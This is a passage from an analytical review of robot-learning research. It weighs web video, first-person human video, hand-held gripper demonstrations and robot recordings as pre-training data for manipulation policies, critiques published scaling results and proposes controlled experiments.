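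Praxis-1 can also adapt to a robot that was absent from its training data. After fine-tuning for the robot that Google used for RT-1, it succeeded in 80.0% of trials on SimplerEnv, a simulated version of real robot tests, according to Runway. The original RT-1 policy succeeded in 52.4%. But RT-1 dates from 2022 and is far smaller, so the gap reflects several years of progress in robot policies as well as any effect of video. Praxis-1's score of 46.2% on RoboLab is hard to interpret for the same reason.

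### What a decisive experiment would vary

Rhoda and Runway ran their own tests and both benefit commercially if web video pre-training works, so an outside replication would be useful. The main weakness, though, is that Rhoda tested only one task and Runway reported only one measure of error, on a task it did not specify. A stronger experiment would vary the amounts of both web video and robot data, because the value of one probably depends on how much of the other the policy has already been trained on.

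Researchers could pre-train five models of equal size on 0, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million hours of web video. They could then train three policies from each model, using 1, 10 or 100 hours of robot data with motor commands. Every model that trains on video would need the same number of training steps, with the smaller collections repeated, so that differences in compute don't affect the comparison. The researchers would also have to check that the repetition itself doesn't weaken the models trained on little video.

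The tasks should include some that appear in the robot data and some that don't, since web video ought to help more with those that don't. At least one task, such as lifting opaque bottles, should depend on forces that video doesn't show. Running each of the 15 policies 200 times on each of ten tasks would take 30,000 trials. At two minutes a trial, that is 1,000 hours of robot time. Ten robots working eight hours a day could finish in less than two weeks, so most of the experiment's cost would come from pre-training.

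The results would show roughly how much robot data a given amount of web video can replace. Suppose a policy with one million hours of web video and 10 hours of robot data performed as well as one with no web video and 100 hours of robot data. On those tasks, the web video would have replaced 90 hours of teleoperation. If web video didn't reduce the robot data needed for the opaque bottles, Brooks's objection would stand for tasks of that kind. To test Runway's claim of equality as well, the researchers would add models pre-trained on matching amounts of robot video, some with motor commands and some without.

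Outside researchers could start more cheaply if the companies released their intermediate models. Praxis-1's published weights let anyone test the finished model, but not vary the web video it was trained on. Runway's comparison used six pre-trained models, and Rhoda's used seven checkpoints. With those, a university laboratory could repeat the robot tests on new tasks without paying to repeat the pre-training.

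## Experiments that scale first-person human video

First-person human video combines some advantages of web video and robot data. It shows people in ordinary places, and recording it doesn't require a robot. It also shows each task from the viewpoint of whoever is doing it, with hands reaching for objects in the middle of the picture, much as a robot recording does. Software can track the hands, and their movements can substitute for motor commands. In 2026, several groups trained robot policies on increasing amounts of this video, up to a million hours, and found that the robots kept improving.

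### Turning hand movements into action labels

Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *EgoDex* that Ego4D, a first-person video dataset, has no built-in hand tracking and doesn't focus on handling objects. They recorded 829 hours of their own video with Apple's Vision Pro headset, which tracks every joint of each hand. The recordings cover 194 tabletop tasks, including tying shoelaces and folding laundry.

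Most other footage comes from a plain head camera, so developers have to estimate the hand positions afterwards. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, describe how. If the wearer glances left while holding a cup still, the hand moves right in the picture, although the arm did nothing. The software therefore estimates the camera's own movement first and converts the wrist's position into room coordinates. The action label for the arm is then:

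ΔWₜ = W₀⁻¹ Wₜ

W₀ is the wrist's position and orientation at the start of an action chunk, and Wₜ is its position and orientation at time t, so ΔWₜ describes how the wrist has moved since the chunk began. A robot's wrist movements can take the same form. For the fingers, an optimiser searches for the joint angles of a 22-joint robot hand that best match 21 tracked points on the human hand.

These labels contain no forces, and they can be badly wrong. In *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) compared a leading single-camera estimator with hand positions measured from several cameras. The estimator misplaced the hand joints by 186 mm on average. The error fell to 16 mm after the researchers shifted, rotated and scaled each estimated hand to fit the measured one, which shows that the estimator got the hand's shape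 roughly right but misjudged where it was in the room.

### EgoScale and its scaling curve

Zheng and colleagues at NVIDIA pre-trained a policy on 20,854 hours of first-person video, most of it from homes, shops and workshops. NVIDIA says this is more than 20 times the size of earlier efforts. The policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA) that learns to predict hand movements, not video. The experiment therefore tests whether a policy can learn from human demonstrations, but not whether a model learns physics by predicting images.

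The researchers trained models on five amounts of video, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, and measured how well each predicted the hand movements in 2,000 human videos that they had kept out of training. The lowest error of each model fell almost exactly on a line:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

L is the mean squared error and D is the amount of video. Ten times as much video adds 2.3 to ln(D), which lowers the error by about 0.007. The paper gives D in hours, but the formula works if D is in thousands of hours. With D in hours, L would be negative above about 3,000 hours, and a squared error can't be negative. With D in thousands of hours, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, a drop of more than a third. It would reach zero at about three million hours, so the line must flatten before then. JD.com plans to collect ten million hours.

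The more important result came from tests on robots. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned each model on teleoperated demonstrations and tested it on five tasks that need nimble fingers, such as separating one card from a deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. Average task progress rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000, or about 0.32 for each tenfold increase. At that rate, another tenfold increase would take the score past its maximum of 1.

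Robot performance closely tracked error on human video, improving as the error fell. This relationship would let developers judge a pre-training run without running a robot. But the models differed only in how much data they were trained on, and any two measures that improve with more data will be correlated in such a comparison.

The policy received camera images and joint readings but no touch signals. It still improved steadily on the card and syringe tasks, which counts against Brooks's view that robots cannot learn dexterity from video. However, for most tasks the policy also trained on 100 robot demonstrations, whose commands contain some information about force.

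The best policies also had a mid-training stage, which used recordings of people and a teleoperated robot doing 344 tabletop tasks in matching scenes with identically placed cameras. The recordings totaled about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. With both stages, the average success rate was 54% higher than without pre-training. Human pre-training alone beat mid-training alone on most tasks.

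Mid-training made the largest difference when robot data was scarcest. Zheng and colleagues gave the policy one robot demonstration of a new task and 100 human demonstrations recorded with matching equipment. It succeeded 88% of the time at folding a shirt and 55% at unscrewing water bottles, with one robot demonstration per bottle. Policies without either the pre-training or the mid-training failed. The mid-training data included other kinds of folding, so the shirt task was not entirely new.

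The benefit of pre-training depended on good finger labels as well as on the footage. A policy pre-trained on wrist movements alone did poorly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too early. Human pre-training also helped a different robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid with three-fingered hands, raising its success rate by over 30 percentage points on both tasks. This result weakens 1X's suggestion that the robot must closely resemble a person, although a two-fingered gripper would be a harder test.

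Zheng and colleagues conclude that human video amplifies robot data and doesn't replace it. That is also Levine's position on surrogate data.

### DYNA-2 and a million hours

Dyna Robotics extended the range fiftyfold in August 2026. Its technical report, *Dyna-2: A 1-Million-Hour Scaling Law for World-Action Models*, presents a world-action model (WAM) that learns to predict video and actions together but predicts only actions when it controls a robot. MarkTechPost's detailed summary of the report, republished by gmagazine, gives the figures.

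Dyna trained models on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million hours of first-person video. Each collection contained the smaller ones and kept the same mix of sources, so only the amount of video changed. Pre-training included no robot recordings. According to topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the action labels came from tracked wrists and grasps.

Secondary accounts differ on the number of tasks because Dyna ran two tests. In the first, before training the models on any robot data, it measured their error in predicting the actions in recordings of 39 robot tasks. In the second, it post-trained the models on 14 other tasks, with at most 10 hours of robot data for each, and ran them on three kinds of robot. The scores of 20, 28, 45 and 53% all come from the second test.

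| Human video | Action error, 39 tasks, no robot training | Mean score, 14 tasks, after robot training | Turning the key of a lock box | Unscrewing a bottle cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.180 | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 10,000 hours | 0.174 | 28% | 0% | 10% |
| 100,000 hours | 0.124 | 45% | 0% | 40% |
| 1,000,000 hours | 0.117 | 53% | 90% | 50% |

Dyna fits the error on robot recordings with the curve 0.306 × D^(−0.0713), where D is in hours, so each tenfold increase in D cuts the error by about 15%. The measured improvement was less regular than the curve, with almost 80% of it coming between 10,000 and 100,000 hours. The curve is also fitted to only four points, which is few for a scaling law. Error on unseen human video fell by only about 4% per tenfold increase, so the extra footage helped the models predict robots' movements more than people's.

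In the lock box task, no model trained on 100,000 hours of video or less ever turned the key, while the model trained on a million hours did so 90% of the time. This is the most striking result and also the hardest to interpret, because a sudden jump in success can hide a more gradual gain in skill. For example, a robot that gets each step of a five-step task right half the time finishes 3% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 90%.

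The jump also accounts for most of the last gain in the average. If every task has equal weight, a rise of 90 points on one of 14 tasks adds 6.4 points to the mean, which went up by 8. The other 13 tasks improved by an average of only about 2 points between 100,000 and one million hours. The largest model was the best on 9 of the 14 tasks, so a tenth of the video or less did at least as well on the other five. These figures suggest that increasing the video to a million hours still added new skills but did little for the other tasks.

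Dyna Robotics advertises the "first true scaling law in robotics powered entirely by human data". EgoScale reported a scaling curve for human data six months earlier, but it measured error on human video rather than robot recordings. The robots that completed tasks in Dyna's tests had also trained on robot data. The company designed and scored the tests itself and has not released its weights or code. According to topicqueue, 27 of the 39 tasks come from a public dataset, so outsiders could repeat part of the evaluation on their own models.

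### Dyna's test of video prediction

Dyna also tested whether predicting video causes the transfer to robots. At every amount of data tested, models that learned to predict both video and actions had lower errors on all 39 robot tasks than models that learned only actions.

In a second experiment, the company kept the video with action labels at 50,000 hours and added footage without labels, which a model can use only for video prediction. Adding 50,000 hours of this footage cut the error on robot recordings from 0.340 to 0.120, while the error on human recordings rose by about 4%. So the unlabelled video made what the model had learned from people more useful for robots.

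This is good evidence that a model learns something general about movement by predicting video. But the benefit shrank when labelled video was plentiful. Adding 750,000 unlabelled hours to 250,000 labelled hours reduced the error by only 16%, from 0.10 to 0.084, compared with 65% in the smaller experiment. Both experiments measured prediction error, so they don't show how many more tasks a robot would complete.

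The company then compared an early version of DYNA-2 with DYNA-1, a VLA. Both had the same pre-training data, post-training data and training settings. Over seven tasks, DYNA-2 succeeded 1.55 times as often as DYNA-1. Its average grade, which presumably gives credit for partial progress, was only 1.12 times as high. DYNA-2 won 65% of the head-to-head comparisons and lost 29%. Dyna thinks these results understate DYNA-2's advantage, because it had tuned its training process for the VLA.

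On Dyna's own premises, both models passed its production criteria nearly every time. At customer sites that neither had seen, DYNA-2 passed 87% of the time and DYNA-1 46%. Operators at the sites did the grading, which is better than having the developers do it, although Dyna chose the evaluators for its comparison of the two models. Two models from one company aren't enough to show how the two families compare in general. *EgoStudy* (2026) also examines this question by scaling first-person data for both families.

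### Equal hours of human and robot data

*HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison that EgoScale and DYNA-2 lack, between human video and the same number of hours of robot data. It pre-trained the same WAM separately on up to 5,000 hours of first-person human video and on up to 5,000 hours of recordings from several kinds of robot. The robot recordings included the robots' actions, which Runway left out of its comparison of web and robot video. Each model started from the video generator Wan2.2 and, after pre-training, was trained on the same 1,500 demonstrations of 15 tasks on AgiBot robots.

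The researchers compared pre-training on human video with pre-training on robot data, keeping the hours, architecture, post-training data, computing budget and evaluation the same. They measured the error in predicting the robot's actions. On new recordings of the 15 post-training tasks, the errors were about equal, at 0.0067 after human video and 0.0071 after robot data. On 25 tasks that were absent from post-training, the error was about 20% lower after human video (0.0204) than after robot data (0.0254).

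On those 25 tasks, the error fell steadily from 0.0234 after pre-training on 100 hours of human video to 0.0204 after 5,000 hours. After robot pre-training, it stayed near 0.025 however much data the model had. If that is right, no amount of this robot data would have matched the human video on unfamiliar tasks.

However, 100 hours of human video contained about 45,000 separate movements, while 100 hours of robot data contained about 8,000, because teleoperated arms move slowly and often stand idle. Ma and colleagues regard this as a real advantage of human video, which is reasonable for anyone who pays for data by the hour. But it also means the model trained on robot data learned from less than a fifth as many examples.

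They had also selected the human video for its variety. They removed from the robot pre-training data any tasks that appeared in post-training or in the tests. If they did not also remove those tasks from the human video, it may have shown people doing some of the "unseen" tasks. The result is strong evidence that varied human video beats repetitive robot data, but weaker evidence about how it compares with equally varied robot data.

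The abstract reports a 24% lower error and success rates that are 52.5 and 90 percentage points higher. These figures compare human pre-training with no pre-training beyond Wan2.2's own, but they are easy to misread because they appear in a sentence about equal amounts of pre-training data. On a real robot, the model with human pre-training succeeded in 92.5% of trials with familiar objects and 90% with new ones, while the model without it succeeded in 40% and 0%. The researchers report no real-robot trials of the model pre-trained on robot data.

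*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) partly fills this gap by running complete trials in the RoboTwin simulator. It compares the two sources at 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 hours and finds that human video gives better results from 500 hours upwards. Success in simulation is better evidence than prediction error, and because the two studies agree, the result in *HumanScale* is less likely to be due to the choice of measure.

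### ZimaBlue and the price of a percentage point

*ZimaBlue* (2026), from JD.com's Joy Future Academy, reports how much first-person video improved a real robot that was also trained on robot data. It tested four versions of a WAM on a Franka arm, all starting from Wan2.2 and ending with the same post-training on DROID. The test was zero-shot because DROID did not include the 12 tasks and the robot had no demonstrations of them. Eight tasks took place in ordinary laboratory conditions, and four added flashing lights, clutter or an unfamiliar tablecloth.

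| Training between Wan2.2 and DROID | Ordinary conditions | Disturbed conditions | All 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 15.0% | 36.1% |
| 6,000 hours of robot data | 57.9% | 22.5% | 46.1% |
| The same, plus 60,000 hours of video | 82.9% | 35.0% | 66.9% |
| The same, plus 120,000 hours of video | 87.9% | 57.5% | 77.8% |

Each version had ten trials per task, so the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two overall averages is about ±10 points. The 21-point gain from the first 60,000 hours of video is clear, but the 10-point gain from robot data and the 11-point gain from the second 60,000 hours are barely distinguishable from chance.

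Robot data and video seem to have helped with different things. With robot data, the arm's success at closing a microwave door, which requires sustained contact, rose from 0 in 10 to 9 in 10. The first 60,000 hours of video helped most with moving bread and stacking bowls or blocks, and the second 60,000 hours helped mainly under disturbed conditions. In ordinary conditions, the arm pushed down a toaster lever well with or without either kind of data. This fits the idea that a robot learns what should happen in the scene from video and how to make contact from robot data.

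The robot data added 1.7 points per 1,000 hours, compared with 0.35 points per 1,000 hours for the first 60,000 hours of video. At the scale available, video still added more in total, so the answers to the first two of the four questions can conflict. At the Chinese selling prices quoted earlier, 6,000 hours of robot data would cost 3 to 6 million yuan and 60,000 hours of video would cost 6 to 18 million, so a percentage point would cost roughly the same from either source.

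This seems to contradict *HumanScale*, where human video was at least as useful per hour as robot data. But the two studies use very different amounts of data, and the first few thousand hours of any source usually help the most. The order of training also matters, since the ZimaBlue team added video only to a model already trained on robot data.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of human video, because the "egocentric" footage also included simulated and real robot recordings, with the actions left out, and the versions with more video received more training overall. The controller's design also mattered. When the researchers removed a small, fast network that corrects the robot's movements between the large model's predictions, the full version's score fell from 77.8% to 63.9%.

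JoyAI-RA 0.5, a related model from the same laboratory, also kept improving as its human video grew from about 5,300 to 53,000 hours, according to topicqueue.

### When everyday video does not help

Li, Prakash and colleagues studied a much smaller collection in more detail to learn what would make ordinary internet video useful. They chose 532 videos of people cooking without trying to move like a robot. Because other cameras had filmed the same scenes, they could calculate accurate hand positions for 28 hours of footage. They then trained policies on this footage and robot demonstrations together (co-training) and tested them on six tasks with new objects and backgrounds.

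| Robot demonstrations per task | Robot data only | With 28 hours of human video |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12.0% | 41.7% |
| 250 | 32.5% | 53.6% |
| 500 | 53.6% | 66.1% |

The gain from adding human video fell from 30 points to 12 as robot data grew, and a developer with thousands of demonstrations of one task might gain almost nothing. With 28 hours of cooking videos and 250 demonstrations per task, the robot did as well as with 500 demonstrations per task and no video, although each average has a margin of error of 8 to 15 points.

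The gains also depended on details that a larger experiment could easily hide. With 150 demonstrations per task:

- Replacing the accurate hand positions with estimates from a single camera reduced success from about 42% to 25%.
- Using the same input and output layers for human and robot actions, as π0 does, reduced it to 17.5%.
- Compressing each image into a single list of numbers reduced it to 15%, hardly better than using no human video.

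In a separate test on one task, where objects appeared at very different sizes in the human and robot images, the human video gave no benefit.

Li, Prakash and colleagues found more transfer when separate layers let the network treat a hand and a gripper differently. That weakens Levine's objection that transfer shrinks as a model gets better at telling the two apart. It favours the reader who compared bodies to languages, which a model can distinguish and still learn from jointly.

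The amount of video mattered less than its variety. The cooking videos worked better than 145 hours of EgoDex, which has accurate hand tracking but few different scenes. The researchers also examined whether the policy had learned movements or only where to look. On five of the six tasks, robots trained without human video came within a few centimetres of the object but missed it, and adding human video to the training corrected many of these misses. The result for pouring was less clear, because robots trained without human video often failed to get near the object.

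Noisy labels did less harm in EgoScale, which used estimated hand positions for most of its footage and still improved steadily. Perhaps random errors average out over 20,000 hours, though systematic errors, such as consistently misjudging how far away the hand is, would not.

### From first-person video to internet video

Most of this evidence supports a narrower claim than the one made for general web video. The footage shows hands at work from the right viewpoint, usually without cuts, and most of it has action labels. Developers either paid people to record much of it or selected it carefully.

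Web pre-training alone did not give robots the same abilities. *HumanScale* and *ZimaBlue* each tested a model that was trained on robot demonstrations directly after Wan2.2's web pre-training, with no first-person video in between. One never succeeded with unfamiliar objects, and the other completed 36% of its tasks. First-person video therefore taught the models trained on it something that Wan2.2 had not learned from general video, or had not learned in a form that a robot could use. *ZimaBlue* attributes this to the animation, special effects and edited transitions in web video, and to training that rewards plausible images over accurate predictions. But neither study trained a model without Wan2.2's web pre-training, so the web video may still have helped.

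Two findings do make internet video a more plausible source of training data. Ma and colleagues took their footage from HumanNet, a collection of a million hours of video of human activity gathered from the web, of which more than 800,000 hours are first-person. Useful first-person video therefore already exists online, although the researchers used only about 0.6% of it and chose that part for its variety. Dyna's experiment with unlabelled footage shows that a model needs hand-tracking labels for only some of its training video.

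Nobody has yet shown that video with a different viewpoint and subject also helps. Dyna could test this by repeating its experiment with 50,000 labelled hours and adding 50,000 hours of general web video in place of unlabelled first-person footage. If the error on robot recordings again fell from 0.340 to about 0.120, the case for first-person video would extend to general web video. If it stayed above 0.3, developers would have to keep paying people to wear cameras, or search the web for the small share of video that looks like their recordings.

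## Experiments that scale robot data

The rival approach relies on recordings that include actions a robot can carry out. Teleoperation used to be the main way to get them, but people can now also record them with hand-held grippers. The best-known design, the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), is a two-fingered gripper with a camera. Software reconstructs the gripper's path from the video, and a robot with a matching gripper can follow that path. This avoids translating human finger positions into gripper positions, but Levine counts recordings from hand-held grippers as surrogate data because no robot takes part. Several of the largest experiments in this area used no robot recordings in pre-training.

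### More places, fewer repetitions

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how many places and objects a policy must train on before it can do the same task somewhere new. They recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with UMI grippers and ran over 15,000 trials on real robots. Each policy learned only one task. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad, facing forward.

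For each task, the researchers recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different bottle or mouse in each. They trained policies on between 1 and 32 of these environment-object pairs and tested them in eight new environments with new objects. Testers scored each step of the task, and a perfect run scored 1. The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

Pouring: 1 − S = 1.07 × N^(−0.58)

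Mouse: 1 − S = 1.26 × N^(−0.68)

S is the average score and N is the number of pairs. Doubling N cuts the shortfall from a perfect score by about 33% for pouring and 38% for the mouse task. The researchers calculate that reaching 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs. The same method gives about 3,200 for pouring. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the six data points on each curve, and the formula assumes that the shortfall can shrink to zero.

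Collecting more demonstrations in the same places helped much less. Scores stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations per pair, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. Extra objects helped only when there were few environments. In a single environment, training on four bottles instead of one raised the pouring score from 0.14 to 0.36, but with 16 environments it rose only from 0.73 to 0.74. Li, Prakash and colleagues similarly found that human video of varied cooking scenes was more useful than a larger collection from a few settings.

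Lin, Hu and colleagues therefore recommend recording 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, using one object per environment. They tried this on two further tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected all the data for these two tasks in one afternoon. Success rates on the four tasks were between 85% and 92.5%.

The test covered eight environments, with two new objects in each and five trials per environment, although the paper says such a policy works in "any" new environment. With 40 trials per task, a 90% success rate has a 95% Wilson interval from 77% to 96%. The standard deviation of results between environments was 10 to 19 points. The objects were new examples of familiar kinds, and no policy had to do a new task.

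The policies also depended on general pre-training. Their image encoder was DINOv2, a Meta model already trained on a large set of images. The pouring policy scored 0.90 with this encoder fine-tuned on the demonstrations, but 0.03 with an encoder of the same size that started from random weights. Varied demonstrations apparently taught the robot to pour in new places only because the encoder was pre-trained. DINOv2 learned from still images, however, so this result doesn't show that video is needed.

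### Half a million hours from wearable devices

The company Generalist has trained on far more data of this kind. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, reports 270,000 hours of "real-world manipulation trajectories" from homes, warehouses and workplaces, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, the company collects as many hours in three weeks as there are in all of GR00T 2's teleoperation data.

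Generalist's *GEN-1*, from April 2026, says that the pre-training data for both GEN-0 and GEN-1 came from people wearing low-cost devices and included no robot data. By then, the dataset had reached more than 500,000 hours. GEN-0 is easily mistaken for evidence about robot recordings because its announcement mentions both robots and data collection devices.

Generalist pre-trained models on different amounts of this data, then post-trained them on 16 sets of tasks. The error in predicting the next action fell with more pre-training data on every set, following the formula:

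L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the error after post-training, D is the number of recorded movements in pre-training, and D_c and α are constants fitted for each set of tasks. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same proportion. Unlike the curve for RoboJEPA, the formula has the error approach zero as data increases. Real error can't keep falling this way indefinitely, because people do the same task in slightly different ways and no model can predict every difference.

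The effect of more data also depended on model size. A model with one billion parameters soon stopped improving, while models with six and seven billion continued to improve. Generalist calls the small model's plateau ossification, meaning that its weights can no longer absorb new data. A flat scaling curve can therefore mean that the model is too small, and that a larger one would still improve with more data.

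These curves measure prediction error, which Lin, Hu and colleagues found often did not match real robot performance. But Generalist also ran blind comparisons on robots, where more pre-training data raised the success rate with only 5.6 hours of task-specific data. The highest rates, up to 99%, came from models post-trained on more than 550 hours.

GEN-1 needed only about one hour of robot data per task. The company compared it with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pre-training:

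| Task | No pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence for pre-training, since both figures come from versions of the same model. The rise to 99% is harder to attribute to a single cause, because GEN-1 had more data and Generalist also added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new methods for running the model. The company acknowledges that some other tasks did not reach 99%.

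Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a model that was still improving after more than eight months of pre-training, although the company changed the model's design during that time. GEN-1.5 can attempt a new task after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, and 83% of the time after ten training steps on five minutes of data per task.

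Generalist's models need little robot data for a new task, and the company says it trained GEN-1 from scratch on its own recordings. A small robot data requirement is therefore not evidence for web video in particular, though supporters of video often argue that a video model needs only a few hours of robot data for a new task. It is not evidence for teleoperation either, because Generalist left teleoperation out of pre-training.

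Other developers have had similar results with hand-held grippers. Xiaomi (2026) pre-trained a policy on 100,000 hours of UMI recordings and found that its prediction error fell steadily as the data and the model grew. Xiaomi then post-trained the policy on data that included over 7,200 hours of its own robot recordings. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) reports that accurate hand-held demonstrations can replace teleoperation in post-training as well. If that holds for a wide range of tasks, Levine was wrong to say that surrogate data can only supplement real robot data, at least when the surrogate data is this similar to real robot data.

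### Recordings from real robots

Experiments that scale robot recordings are smaller but also show steady gains. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) increases the pre-training data for LingBot-VLA from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, recorded on nine robot platforms. The model's success rate on real-world tasks rose throughout this range, with no sign of levelling off.

*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) gives success rates for a WAM trained on four amounts of data, each of which contains the smaller ones:

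| Training data | Success on the main robot |
|---|---|
| 300 hours | 17.1% |
| 1,200 hours | 22.6% |
| 5,000 hours | 27.3% |
| 30,000 hours | 44.1% |

Success rose by about 2 to 3 points per doubling of data up to 5,000 hours, and by 6.5 points per doubling after that. However, the researchers did not keep computing power equal, so some of the gain may come from longer training. More data also didn't fix every weakness, as no model closed a zip in any of 240 trials on either of the study's two robots.

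In *HumanScale*, by contrast, error on unfamiliar tasks hardly changed as robot pre-training data grew to 5,000 hours. Repetition in the data could explain the difference. The findings of Lin, Hu and colleagues suggest that new hours add little if most of them show the same objects in the same rooms.

### Robot data can make human video more useful

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues found in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* that human video becomes more useful as a policy trains on more robot data. If the video simply replaced robot data, it should become less useful. They fine-tuned π0.5 on an equal mix of robot recordings and first-person human video. The video totalled only 14 hours, with three to five per task.

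They treated the person as another kind of robot. Tracking software gave the position of each hand, and the policy learned to predict the hand's movement in the same way as a robot arm's. It learned when to open and close the gripper from robot data alone, because it is hard to judge from video how far a hand is open. Each of the four tests involved something that appeared in the human video but not in the robot data:

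| Task | Shown only in the human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | A new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | A new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows are success rates, and the other two are scores for objects placed correctly. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) describes the overall gain as roughly twofold, but the average rose from 42% to about 66%, and scores roughly doubled only on the two tidying tasks. The egg result is better than it looks, because the starting score of 57% is close to the 50% a robot would get by putting eggs into the two cartons at random.

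Kareer and colleagues then repeated the tests with policies that had trained on less varied robot data. One policy started from an image-and-text model with no robot pre-training. Others trained on 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the combinations of scenes and tasks that the company had recorded on the target robots. The last policy also trained on data from many other robots.

Human video gave no benefit with no robot pre-training or with 25% of the combinations. On the dresser task, it didn't help at 50% either and may have hurt performance. It clearly helped at 75% and above, and helped most when pre-training included other robots.

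The egg task shows why robot data and human video can complement each other. Physical Intelligence reports that, without human video, sorting stopped improving after about 60% of the robot data, but with human video it kept improving. The robot data covered picking up eggs and putting them in cartons, but never sorting them by colour. More robot data therefore couldn't teach the robot to sort by colour, but it did make the robot better at learning to do so from human video.

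The researchers suggest that human video helps more after more varied pre-training because the policy then represents human and robot images more similarly. They plotted the policy's internal features for both kinds of image on a two-dimensional map. With little pre-training, the two kinds formed separate groups, and with more varied pre-training the groups overlapped. The overlap increased along with the benefit from human video, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other. It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the variety of the pre-training data and how much from the amount, since both probably grew together.

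This result counts against the argument by Levine, a co-author of the paper, that a better model will more easily tell a hand from a gripper and so transfer less between them. Better pre-training brought the two kinds of data closer together. However, the experiment varied the pre-training data, not the model's size, so a larger model could still behave as he predicted.

Human video was also about as useful as data from a different robot. For the table-clearing task, the team collected 400 demonstrations on another type of arm. Both these demonstrations and the human video improved the policy, but neither was as useful as data from the target robot. For the egg and dresser tasks, human video was nearly as useful as a similar amount of data from the target robot.

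Li, Prakash and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, since human video helped less as they added robot data. But they added demonstrations of the tested task, which can teach the same things as the video. Kareer and colleagues added robot data from other tasks and places, which gave the policy more general skills. Whether adding robot data makes human video more or less useful seems to depend on the kind of robot data.

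Robot pre-training is not always necessary. *EgoScale* and *HumanScale* improved robot performance by pre-training on thousands of hours of human video and no robot data. A policy may need robot pre-training to learn from a few hours of human video, but not to learn from a very large collection.

### Five additions to robot data

In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute compared human video with other ways to supplement robot data. They trained 89 VLA policies and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real trials. For the baseline policy, they started from an image-and-text model and trained it on 523 hours of data from the target robots. They then added five types of data, one at a time, and used human video in two ways.

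| Added data | Effect |
|---|---|
| Images with text about objects and their positions | Better in changed scenes, on new tasks and at following instructions |
| Written descriptions of the robot recordings | The same gains, mainly when used early in training |
| 1,150 hours from other robots | The same gains, mainly when used early in training |
| 2,271 hours of human video, as latent actions | Helped only when robot data was scarce |
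| The same human video, as written descriptions | Better in changed scenes, on new tasks and at following instructions |
| Robot actions written as discrete codes | No significant gain; one version did worse on new tasks |

Learning latent actions in an extra training stage made no difference when the researchers compared the policy with one that had trained on data from other robots. The extra stage had at first seemed to help on new tasks, but the policy that used it had also trained for longer. The researchers then varied the amount of robot data and found that latent actions helped most when there was little of it. This agrees with the earlier results for LAPA, which had only 150 robot demonstrations per task.

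A vision-language model wrote the descriptions of the movements in each clip. Policies trained on these descriptions followed instructions better, especially when the descriptions remained in the training data until the end and the instructions named unfamiliar objects. Human video therefore helped these policies more with understanding objects and instructions than with learning to move, which is a weaker kind of transfer than supporters of video expect.

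However, the study did not test their main proposal. Its policies never learned to predict video and, unlike Kareer and colleagues, the researchers did not track hands. They list world models and detailed hand movements as future work.

None of the additions made a significant difference to familiar tasks. *Open-HumanWAM* shows a similar pattern for a policy that does predict video. As first-person video increased from 100 to 50,000 hours, success in familiar simulated scenes stayed between 87.4% and 89.0%, while success in new scenes rose from 49.1% to 73.2%. A company that tests only the tasks in its robot data could easily conclude, wrongly, that other data doesn't help.

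The useful additions also worked well together. With all of them, the Toyota policy succeeded in 72.6% of trials on new simulated tasks. After fine-tuning on 200 demonstrations per task, it achieved 90.2% progress on three long real-world tasks, such as packing a string bag, and did better than a policy pre-trained only on the target robots' data.

### Adapting a general video model to robots

Training a general video model on robot video before it learns any actions can also make it a much better starting point for robot control. In Stanford's OpenWAM, adapting Wan2.2 in this way raised success on the long LIBERO tasks from 68.4% to 97.8%. The adapted and unadapted versions had the same architecture and the same training on demonstrations.

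But the Stanford team also made the model causal at the same stage, and *OpenWAM* states that the gain measures the combined effect of the two changes. To separate the effects, the team could make a second copy of Wan2.2 causal by training it on the same number of hours of general video. If that copy also reached about 97%, the robot content of the video would have contributed almost nothing.

Training on demonstrations was also short, at 10,000 steps of ten examples each. The unadapted model had only 100,000 examples from which to learn what the robot looked like, how to predict in order and how to choose actions. More training might have closed part of the gap.

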